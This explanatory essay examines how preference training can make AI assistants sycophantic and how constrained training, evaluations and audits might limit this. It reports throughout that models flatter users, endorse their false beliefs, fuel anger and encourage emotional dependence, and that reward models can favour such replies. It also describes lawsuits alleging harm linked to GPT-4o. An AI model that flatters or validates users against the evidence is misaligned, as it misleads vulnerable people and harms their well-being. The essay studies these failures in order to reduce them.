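Training on people's preferences does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ equal 1 if reply $y$ endorses the belief in prompt $x$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose the starting model endorses it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$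 is the strength of the drift penalty, as before. (The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse.) The formula for the best policy under RLHF then gives the share of agreeing replies after training:

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

This is above $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few very popular flattering replies can raise sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

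For example, suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% have a reward of 0.8 and 10% have a reward of 2, for an average of 0.92. The result depends on $\beta$, because training pushes harder for reward when $\beta$ is smaller.

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Agreement after training | Penalty on agreement that keeps it at or below 30% |
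|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.77 |

With the same reward model, training slightly reduces sycophancy if the drift penalty is strong, but produces a model that almost always agrees if the penalty is weak.

The learned reward in turn depends on the people who compare answers. If the reward model fits their preferences exactly, it gives agreeing replies a higher average reward than corrections only when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Raters can choose agreement most of the time without meeting this condition. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, raters choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative.

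Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, so the conjecture would fit OpenAI's suspicion about the new signal.

Researchers tested whether public reward models score replies that agree with a user's mistake higher than replies that correct it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

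Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that people only weakly preferred agreement overall in three preference datasets. They subtracted how often people chose the less validating answer from how often they chose the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited to represent diverse values. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about training on ratings from ordinary use.

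AI judges can introduce a similar bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubrics rewarded these values, 37.9% with a neutral judge and 36.9% when the rubrics rewarded the opposite values. A felt-support channel scored by an AI judge could therefore reward some sycophancy. Making an assistant cold seems a poor remedy, since rewarding the opposite values reduced inappropriate agreement by only one percentage point compared with the neutral judge.

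### The penalty that a limit implies

Shapira and colleagues then require that training not raise agreement with false beliefs above the starting model's level:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[A(x,y)\big].$$

Among the policies that meet this limit, they choose the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They prove that a developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing reply, where

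$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}.$$

In the previous formula, subtracting $\lambda$ from every agreeing reply's reward multiplies $m_1$ by $\exp(-\lambda/\beta)$. The share of agreeing replies stays at $p$ when the reduced $m_1$ equals $m_0$, and solving that equation for $\lambda$ gives the formula for the penalty. If $m_1$ was already smaller than $m_0$, no penalty is needed.

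Here the limit determines the weight. Choosing the policy closest to ordinary RLHF is the same as maximising reward minus the drift penalty under the limit, so $\lambda^*$ is the limit's multiplier. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.15, so allowing one more percentage point of agreement would improve that objective by about 0.0015.

The last column of the table shows why the developer can't keep the same penalty when other parts of training change. If she sets it at 0.15 and later reduces $\beta$ to 0.1, the model still agrees with more than 99% of false beliefs. Enforcing the same limit would then require raising the penalty to 0.77.

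The limit counts all agreeing replies equally, however bad they are. At $\beta = 0.5$ with the correct penalty, the model agrees exactly 30% of the time, as before, but the popular flattering replies have grown from 10% of agreeing replies before training to 55%. To prevent this, a designer would need to score the degree of agreement or put a separate limit on the worst kind. The limit also doesn't reduce any sycophancy the starting model already has.

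A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with one multiplier for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This version limits only the average level of agreement, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy, but they have not tested their own correction. The correction would need a reliable detector of agreement, and training would tend to favor responses that the detector misjudges.

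### Separating pressure from evidence

A detector that only measures agreement doesn't show whether the user gave the assistant a good reason to change its answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides sycophancy into two failures: giving in to social pressure and ignoring evidence. A model that never changes its answer avoids the first failure but not the second.

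They built 800 groups of prompts. Each group has one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. The user always argues for the same answer, speaking as a student, a specialist or a Nobel laureate. For each passage, the researchers also recorded an answer given without any pressure. They then trained models with GRPO on a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** rewards a reply that does not contradict the unpressured answer.
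- **Context fidelity** rewards a reply that follows from the unpressured answer to the same evidence.
- **Position consistency** applies when the evidence goes against the user. It rewards taking the position that the evidence supports, so that a vague reply earns nothing.
- **Agreement suppression** penalises hedging and support for the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** applies to mathematics and physics.

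Removing a term mainly worsened the behaviour it was meant to control. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the pressure term raised the measured shift under stronger pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, while the other scores changed little. This suggests that the channels are separate enough to measure and limit individually.

On a separate benchmark in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate of five models fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points but stayed above 50% for all five. The training data contained no such prompts. The method did not help when users stressed their emotional investment in an opinion, and it did not reduce sycophancy about moral questions or about how a user frames a problem. Much of what OpenAI described in April 2025, such as validating doubts and fuelling anger, seems closer to these cases than to a false claim of expertise.

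The agreement term also applies when the evidence supports the user. When an expert is right, the correct reply therefore earns slightly less reward, and the other terms have to compensate. Mohsin and colleagues chose the weights by trial and set no limits. A constrained version could cap how far answers move under pressure, set a minimum for how far they move in response to evidence, and use the multipliers to balance the two.

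### What OpenAI measured afterwards

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported that it was less sycophantic and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This comes closer to the release test missing in April, but OpenAI gave no score below which it would block a launch. It reported three comparisons for an updated GPT-5:

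| OpenAI's source for emotional reliance | Compared with | Fall in unwanted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of difficult test conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 95% |
| Estimate for real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 42% |

The 95% comes from the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. On a similar test for psychosis, mania and delusions, it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built both tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so a different model would probably have scored higher even without real improvement. On a separate test of factual questions, the updated model's hallucination rate rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

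The clinicians used a different comparison model, so their lower figure does not contradict the other two. But they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, so a limit of, say, 2% unacceptable replies would depend heavily on whose judgements the automated grader was trained on.

These tests grade the model's replies but do not measure whether users come to rely on it more. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million. If the share was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people.

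OpenAI has also described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In CMDP terms, they add relevant history to the state. OpenAI said that in its tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the safeguard may have little effect on user approval. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence.

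OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a broader test that more than 80 licensed specialists helped develop. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, just over half of which concern non-acute situations. The specialists gave each helpful or harmful behaviour between −10 and 10 points. In a simple total, points for empathy could offset those lost for failing to recognise danger, so a release limit should use a separate count of serious failures. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so the scores are not independent clinical validation.

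OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report of 10 October 2026, says at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from the model. The newspaper linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, though this does not show that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-5 was over two-thirds less sycophantic than GPT-4o. It also said that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

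### Independent tests of newer models

Outside tests also show improvement. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real chats, which made the simulations more realistic but left the work partly dependent on the companies it assessed. According to Digital Trends, Transluce also found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

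Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six major models. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly. Even these conversations are short compared with the months it might take someone to become dependent on an assistant.

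ChatGPT's version for teenagers failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). A release limit meant to protect teenagers would have to apply to that version separately.

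## A proposed well-being mode and the choice of its limits

The most developed proposal for a well-being assistant is a position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In it, Anderson and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers train and evaluate for longer-term well-being. They cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it, and another in which sycophantic models increased dependence. They ask for constrained training but give no algorithm and no limits. OpenAI likewise published no score below which it would block a launch.

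### What the mode would do

A user would pick one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks things through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. When the assistant pushes back, it would give a short reason based on her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or change the role. It would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. It would first slow down and point out the pattern, and suggest outside help only if that was not enough.

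In training, helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency would be separate targets whose weights depend on the context and the chosen role. Unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement of escalation would be failure modes with explicit bounds. Anderson and colleagues also want constraints on harm to other people and on differences in who gets affirmed and who gets challenged. In a CMDP, the targets would make up the reward, and each failure mode would be a cost with a limit.

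The reward should reflect what happens after the conversation, which takes a lot of work to measure. The easiest substitute is to score a single reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. Using a model that predicts from a partial conversation how things will turn out takes more work. Comparing whole conversations by later outcomes, for example by preferring those that users regret less, takes the most.

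Anderson and colleagues suggest using the predictions through potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the predicted outcome in state $s$, training adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each turn. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a question that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 0.40 to 0.55 earns about 0.15 immediately. If $\Phi$ is zero once the conversation has ended, the discounted terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. The shaping therefore changes neither the best policy nor the multipliers, even if the predictions are poor. But someone still has to collect the real outcome and put it in the reward, because the shaping terms alone give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

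Some critics would keep ordinary preference training for everyone, since an assistant that puts long-run well-being first could feel intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode is optional. This protects people who don't want it, but it doesn't help those who never open the settings. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, for example, went to people who hadn't chosen a special mode. The default assistant should therefore also have limits on the worst failures, and the well-being mode should have stricter ones.

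Other critics would change only the product, not the training, because that is faster. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep undermining such features. The sleep reminders on a Chinese video app support their argument. The app added them without changing what its recommender maximised, and they increased late-night use. But a developer can also change which replies users receive without retraining the model. LARA, which chooses among a frozen model's replies, did nearly as well as retraining on a single limit. The limit has to influence which reply the user receives, and a developer can arrange that during training or afterwards.

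### Defining an event that raters can recognise

To build the mode, a team would need a way to count and limit "unjustified agreement". The following procedure illustrates how it might do so, but is not part of the proposal.

1. Define each channel as an event that raters can recognise in a conversation.
2. Measure how often the event happens now and how well raters agree about it.
3. Train versions at several limits and plot what each limit costs.
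4. Choose a limit, and record who chose it and why.
5. State in advance which limit gives way if no version can meet them all.

OpenAI describes a similar cycle for sensitive conversations, in which it maps possible harms, measures them, has outside experts review its definitions, changes the model and measures again. Its description does not include choosing an acceptable rate or working out what would have to be given up to achieve it.

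Suppose the team starts with relationship advice and a channel called unsupported endorsement, which counts replies that affirm the user's view of another person's motives when the only evidence in the conversation is the user's feeling. Replying "he's clearly punishing you" after one unanswered message would count, but "That sounds painful" would not. Because the cost is yes-or-no, the limit is a rate.

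Two raters each read the same 1,000 replies. One flags 220 and the other 180, and they agree on 140 of these. They therefore give the same verdict on 880 replies, or 88%. But raters who flagged replies at random at those rates would agree 68% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.63,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disputes concern conditional replies such as "if he's ignoring you, that's unfair". The team adds a rule for these and tries again. Each rater now flags 200 replies, 170 of them in common, and corrected agreement rises to 0.81. The current rate is 20%.

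An existing rubric has reached agreement in this range. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a safety evaluation called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot encouraged reliance on AI instead of human help. The worst item in each of five safety dimensions determined that dimension's rating, so warmth could not make up for a missing crisis line. The clinicians' corrected agreement was 0.77, above the researchers' required 0.70. Both the researchers and the clinicians work for the mental-health company Spring Health, so an outside replication would be useful.

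Broad qualities are harder to agree on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and boundaries. Despite a 90-minute calibration session, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. For boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5. If a limit required a score of at least 3, every reply would pass with the second psychiatrist and at most 8% with the first. Averaging their scores would not represent either psychiatrist's view.

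Besides their rubrics, the two studies differed in their statistics, and Bentley's raters shared an employer and read whole conversations. Even with specific items, her clinicians had some sharp disputes, and their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Jafari and colleagues think that better measurement would not remove the disagreement they found, because they traced it through interviews to different clinical philosophies. They may be right, but a definition based on events at least separates whether an event occurred from how often it should be allowed. Clinicians can agree that a reply endorsed an unsupported view and still disagree about whether to allow that in 2% or 10% of replies, so somebody has to set that limit openly.

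Training needs far more labels than people can supply, so an automated judge would have to count the events. In the VERA-MH study, four language models used as judges matched 77% to 85% of the ratings of high potential harm that clinicians had agreed on. A judge that detects 80% of events and has no false positives would measure a true rate of 10% as 8%. The team should therefore adjust the limit it uses in training for the events the judge misses, or it will enforce a looser limit than it chose.

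### What each limit costs

The team next trains four versions with different limits and compares them with the current assistant. The reward is the share of sessions that users rate as helpful when they finish. The team also counts cold replies, which fail to acknowledge a user's distress. Two weeks after the conversation, it asks volunteers whether they regret what they did afterward.

| Limit on unsupported endorsement | Sessions rated helpful | Helpful ratings lost per point of tightening | Cold replies | Users with regrets |
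|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (measured rate 20%) | 80.0% | – | 3% | 14% |
| 15% | 79.5% | 0.1 | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 0.2 | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 0.5 | 6% | 9% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 1.2 | 11% | 9% |

Each further point of tightening lowers the best attainable reward by more than the last. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves that, in CMDPs generally, the best attainable reward is a concave function of the limits. If the plotted curve bends the other way by more than measurement error, at least one training run probably stopped short of its optimum, and the team should repeat it before drawing conclusions about users.

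The last column matters most for well-being and is also the noisiest. Critics say that long-run measurement is too unreliable and too intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that it is difficult, but reply that the alternative is to train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. They ask only for optional, minimal follow-ups, used first for evaluation.

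In the example, this reply holds for large effects. About 1,000 answers per version would be enough to detect the fall in regret from 14% to 10%, but telling 10% from 9% would take about 13,500. Biased answers distort the individual figures more than the comparison between them. If people with regrets answer half as often as everyone else, the team would measure 7.5% instead of 14% and 5.3% instead of 10%. Both figures would be far too low but in the right order. The comparison is reliable only if the limit doesn't change who answers. It might, because a user whom the assistant contradicted may ignore its survey.

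According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health with Isolated, Encrypted Health Data Controls* (2026), ChatGPT Health stores health conversations separately and does not use them to train OpenAI's foundation models. A well-being mode could protect privacy by following the same rule. Its developer could not then train on users' conversations, but could still use volunteers' survey answers to choose between versions, as in the example, because that choice needs only a total for each version.

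Suppose a panel of clinicians, product staff and users chooses a limit of 10%. The panel records that regret had fallen by four points at that limit, and that lowering it to 5% would reduce helpful ratings by another 2.5 points for a benefit too small to detect. The panel should also record whether the limit applies to each group of users separately, since an average can hide the kind of disparity that Anderson and colleagues want to constrain.

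Every binding limit implies a weight, as *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) shows. By choosing 10%, the panel accepted a loss of 0.2 helpful ratings per point and refused a loss of 0.5. It saw both figures before it decided, and anyone who reads the record can dispute them. The limit is also easier than a weight to check from outside, because a regulator can sample replies and count unsupported endorsements.

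### Where the number can come from

The panel relied on a cost curve and a follow-up survey. Other sources could supply the limit or narrow its range, and different sources suit different channels.

Clinicians have so far mostly helped define good replies. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, rated actual ones and gave general guidance, but the company does not report asking them what failure rate would be acceptable. Moore et al. (2025) similarly extracted 17 features of effective care from documents used to guide and train mental-health providers. These features could also become channels, but someone would still have to decide how often an assistant may depart from them. Clinical judgement is most useful for crisis replies, where every reply should be adequate and the main difficulty is defining "adequate".

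Validated scales work better as a check on a finished version. Totals on the Satisfaction with Life Scale range from 5 to 35. If their standard deviation is 6, a standard test would need about 1,800 users per group to rule out an average fall of half a point. A team could run such a test before a major release, but not for every limit it considers. Neither this scale nor the PERMA Profiler includes a way to convert a score into a rate of endorsement or reliance.

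Surveys of users can also help determine which channels to limit. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports on about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude. Their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. These associations may not be causal, but they are a reason to doubt that a cap on hours would limit dependence well, because it would treat an hour of planned work the same as an hour of compulsive checking.

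Users could set some limits themselves by choosing a role. In the example, the panel's 10% limit could apply to the concierge and the collaborator, while the coach would have a 5% limit, which would make its replies somewhat colder. ChatGPT's selectable personalities are a partial precedent, but they mainly change the assistant's style and do not set explicit limits on its behaviour.

Personal settings also help answer the most serious objection to the mode, that it is paternalistic. Critics say that optimising for well-being imposes contested values and that coaching can become coercion. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, reversibility and transparency, but concede that defaults, labels and wording can still steer people.

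Their answer is stronger for some channels than for others. A limit on unsupported endorsement restricts what the assistant claims about someone it has never met, and takes little freedom from the user. But in the two-state companion model, the assistant met a limit on reliance by giving users less of what they enjoyed, and a user may knowingly prefer nightly comfort to more independence. A provider can reasonably set limits like the one on endorsement for everyone, but outside a crisis the user should set her own limit on reliance.

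Someone who has become dependent may loosen the limit when they most need it. As a compromise, a stricter setting could take effect immediately and a looser one only the next day. This slightly reduces the immediate control that Anderson and colleagues want users to have, so users should agree to the delay when they switch the mode on.

Public deliberation has some precedent in VERA-MH, whose developers published an early version and invited comments for several months. Researchers, AI developers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts or mental illness replied, and VERA-MH's developers used their feedback in the rubric. The respondents were self-selected, and they were consulted on what counts as safe behaviour. A randomly selected panel given the cost table would be better placed to choose a rate, especially for harms to non-users, who have no settings to change.

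The easiest limit to obtain is the assistant's current performance, with a rule that no new version may do worse. In OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance nearly doubled between August and October 2025, while the share on extremism slipped from 93.3% to 92.5%. A strict rule would have blocked the October model over that fall, which could easily be chance if the test had around 1,000 prompts. The rule can prevent decline, but it doesn't show that the current level is good enough. In August it would have set the minimum for emotional reliance at 50.7%, which is far too low.

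Whoever uses these sources will face commercial pressure. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when a user would be better off with less. In the example, loosening the limit from 10% to 15% would raise helpful ratings by one point, which a large provider could detect almost at once. It would also raise regret by two points, but detecting that rise would take about 3,800 survey answers per version, which would arrive two weeks later. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) warns that solutions learned under constraints are not necessarily safe or fair, and that the policies behind the requirements can themselves be sources of bias.

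Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to publish summaries of its behaviour across updates. This is useful, but a provider could loosen the limit from 10% to 15% and still truthfully say the mode is optimised for well-being. The disclosure should therefore include each limit, the measured rate and any change since the last version. Staff with revenue targets should not be able to loosen a limit on their own.

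### When no version meets every limit

Limits can conflict after a change of model even if they were compatible before. One response is to let training loosen them at a stated price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon developed this idea for supervised learning in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, and Ding, Huan and Ribeiro extended it to CMDPs. If $u$ is the amount by which training loosens the limit $d$, and $h(u)$ is the cost that the designer puts on doing so, the problem becomes

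$$\max_{\pi,\; u \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d + u.$$

Training loosens the limit until a little more loosening would add as much penalty as reward. Each further unit of loosening adds less reward, so if the penalty per unit keeps rising, there is only one such point. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives that with the quadratic penalty $h(u) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$, the loosening $u$ equals the multiplier divided by $\beta$.

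Suppose the panel had asked for a 5% limit but allowed training to relax it. Between 5% and 10%, each percentage point of loosening gains 0.5 helpful ratings. Training would loosen the limit to 7% with $\beta = 0.25$, to 5.5% with $\beta = 1$, and to 10% with $\beta = 0.1$. Someone would therefore still have to choose $\beta$ instead of the limit, and $\beta$ is harder to explain to users.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) shows that a quadratic penalty for loosening limits leads to the most loosening where enforcing a limit would reduce reward the most. In the companion model with two limits, the multipliers were 0.8 for reliance and 0.2 for guidance, so with equal values of $\beta$ the limit on reliance would loosen four times as much. This is a bad property for a well-being limit, which often reduces reward substantially because users enjoy what it restricts. A designer can offset this with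 a higher $\beta$ for that limit.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty proportional to the loosening tends to relax only a few limits and leave most alone. Training would keep the 5% limit if the penalty were 0.6 helpful ratings per point, but would loosen it to 10% if the penalty were 0.3. With a single limit, this is the same as the penalty described earlier for exceeding the limit, and it keeps the multiplier from rising above the penalty rate.

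Ding and colleagues tested their method on small problems, including a version of the monitoring task with limits that no policy could meet. On a larger map, a method that didn't relax the limits learned a policy that ignored the area where the agent earned its reward. With relaxed limits, the agent divided its time among all three areas and earned more, but it did so by missing the original requirements. That may be fine for a patrolling robot. When the limit is on users' reliance, however, a person should approve the relaxed limit before release.

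The alternative is to rank the limits in advance. Suppose the panel also caps cold replies at 5%, and the team later moves to a new base model. Its best versions now trade the two failures one for one, from 10% unsupported endorsement with 8% cold replies to 13% with 5%. No version meets both limits. Ignoring any effect on helpful ratings, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Unsupported endorsement (limit 10%) | Cold replies (limit 5%) |
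|---|---|---|
| Equal quadratic costs | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Quadratic cost four times as high for endorsement | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Endorsement limit ranks first | 10% | 8% |
| Cold-reply limit ranks first | 13% | 5% |

The ranking here applies to how far a version exceeds each limit, whereas the strict priority order of Skalse and colleagues applies to the scores themselves. Every version at or below 10% on endorsement therefore counts as equally good on that goal, which leaves the assistant room to be warmer and more helpful.

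For a well-being mode, ranking the few limits that protect people from serious harm seems better than putting a penalty on missing them. A ranking is easy to state in advance, and a team under commercial pressure can't weaken it through small adjustments to $\beta$. Relaxation suits the less serious limits, where a compromise such as 11.5% and 6.5% may be better than missing one limit by a lot. The per-turn requirement for crisis replies should rank above both groups of limits, and the team should accept lower helpful ratings before it loosens any limit. If a version still cannot meet the first-ranked limit, the team should keep the old model in service.

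## Auditing an assistant's limits in use

An assistant can meet sensible limits before release and break them a month later, because its users, its stored memories and the model itself all change, so someone has to measure it in use. Providers don't appear to have published well-being limits that an outsider could check, so outside auditors can only describe what an assistant does. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants behaved in about 47,000 turns of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the companion app Replika, and Character.AI, where people chat with characters that users or the platform created.

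### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning goes from observed behaviour to the reward that best explains it.

To apply it, Chu and colleagues sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help, a significant belief, or no sign of vulnerability. They sorted each reply into one of seven types:

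- a boundary, pushback or a referral to outside help
- relational caring, such as a promise to be there for the user
- functional support, meaning advice or exercises
- a follow-up question
- emotional validation
- agreement with a belief
- anything else, such as small talk or role-play

The method assigns a reward $R(s,a)$ to each type of reply $a$ in each state $s$. It assumes that the chatbot chooses at random but favours replies with a higher long-run value:

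$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

The transition probabilities $P$ come from the transcripts. The fitting procedure starts with an initial reward, computes the policy that reward implies, and compares that policy with the transcripts. It then raises the reward of any reply that appears in the transcripts more often than the policy predicts, and repeats.

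Suppose a chatbot answers distress with a question 60% of the time and with advice 40% of the time. If both replies have the same effect on what the user says next, the inferred reward for the question is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If advice leads to later states worth 0.2 more, the gap in reward has to be 0.61 to explain the same behaviour.

An inferred reward summarises the combined behaviour of the model, its system prompt and any safety filters. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the company's training objective. Many rewards also explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, the shaping terms in the previous section would leave this policy unchanged, so no number of transcripts could show whether they are present.

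An auditor using this method also cannot distinguish a limit from a weight. If the two-state companion assistant guides reliant users on a third of their turns, the cause could be a limit on reliance, a fixed weight with some added randomness, or a sentence in the system prompt.

The inferred probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ are more useful than the reward. Where data are plentiful, they nearly match simple counts. On held-out conversations, the two approaches differed by about 2% or less in the average probability they gave to the actual next reply. The method helps mainly where data are thin. Chu and colleagues had only 32 training turns in which Character.AI users expressed a significant belief, and in that situation the method gave the actual reply about three times as much probability as smoothed counts did.

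The five states leave out the history of the conversation. A simpler model that also used the chatbot's previous reply predicted the next reply better on all three platforms. The states also don't include a measure of reliance, so the audit covers how the chatbots reply but not what happens to their users.

### What the audit found

The platforms differed most when users described their own distress. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% interval excludes zero.

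| Reply | GPT-4.1 minus Character.AI | GPT-4.1 minus Replika | Character.AI minus Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional support | +25* | +30* | +6 |
| Follow-up question | +9 | −13 | −22* |
| Emotional validation | −11* | −1 | +11* |
| Anything else | −17* | −12 | +5 |

GPT-4.1 gave advice, Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. When users asked for help, all three usually offered functional support, with no significant differences between them.

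These figures reflect differences between the datasets as much as between the products. The GPT-4.1 conversations come from a controlled study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with memory and a minimal system prompt. The others are transcripts that users donated, 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. The Character.AI transcripts involve 112 characters, and averaging over them may explain why no response dominates.

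Chu and colleagues also measured change over the four-week study. When GPT-4.1 users described distress with an internal cause, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week, or 25 points from the first week to the fourth. It fell by about 20 points for distress with an external cause. Boundaries, pushback and referrals rose by about 11 points in replies to distress with an internal cause. Across all GPT-4.1 replies, boundaries and referrals accounted for nearly all of the growth in this category, and substantive disagreement with the user for only 8%.

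The fall in questions is better established for distress with outside causes than for distress from within. A separate analysis of the raw counts, which allowed for differences between users, confirmed the fall for outside causes. It also estimated a fall for distress from within, but that result could be due to chance. Changes in what users talked about don't seem to explain the trend, because the mix of the five states stayed stable and the fall was just as large when the mix was held at its first-week values. The chatbot's memory of earlier sessions is a plausible cause, but the audit didn't include a comparison without memory.

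A test of only first conversations would have missed this change. It is unknown whether the change harmed anyone. Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as a way to keep distressed people from ruminating, but they did not analyze how the decline related to how users fared afterwards.

### When the detector misses most cases

Chu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the whole collection, and two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand as a check. Gemini's recall, the share of boundaries, pushback and referrals that it found, was only 29% by one researcher's labels and 34% by the other's. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that belonged in the category, was 85% and 92% respectively.

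An auditor can correct an observed rate for both kinds of error:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{observed rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a provider limits one kind of unwanted reply to 5% of all replies, and a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 flags 3%. The provider appears to meet the limit, but the true rate is $3\% \times 0.9 / 0.3 = 9\%$.

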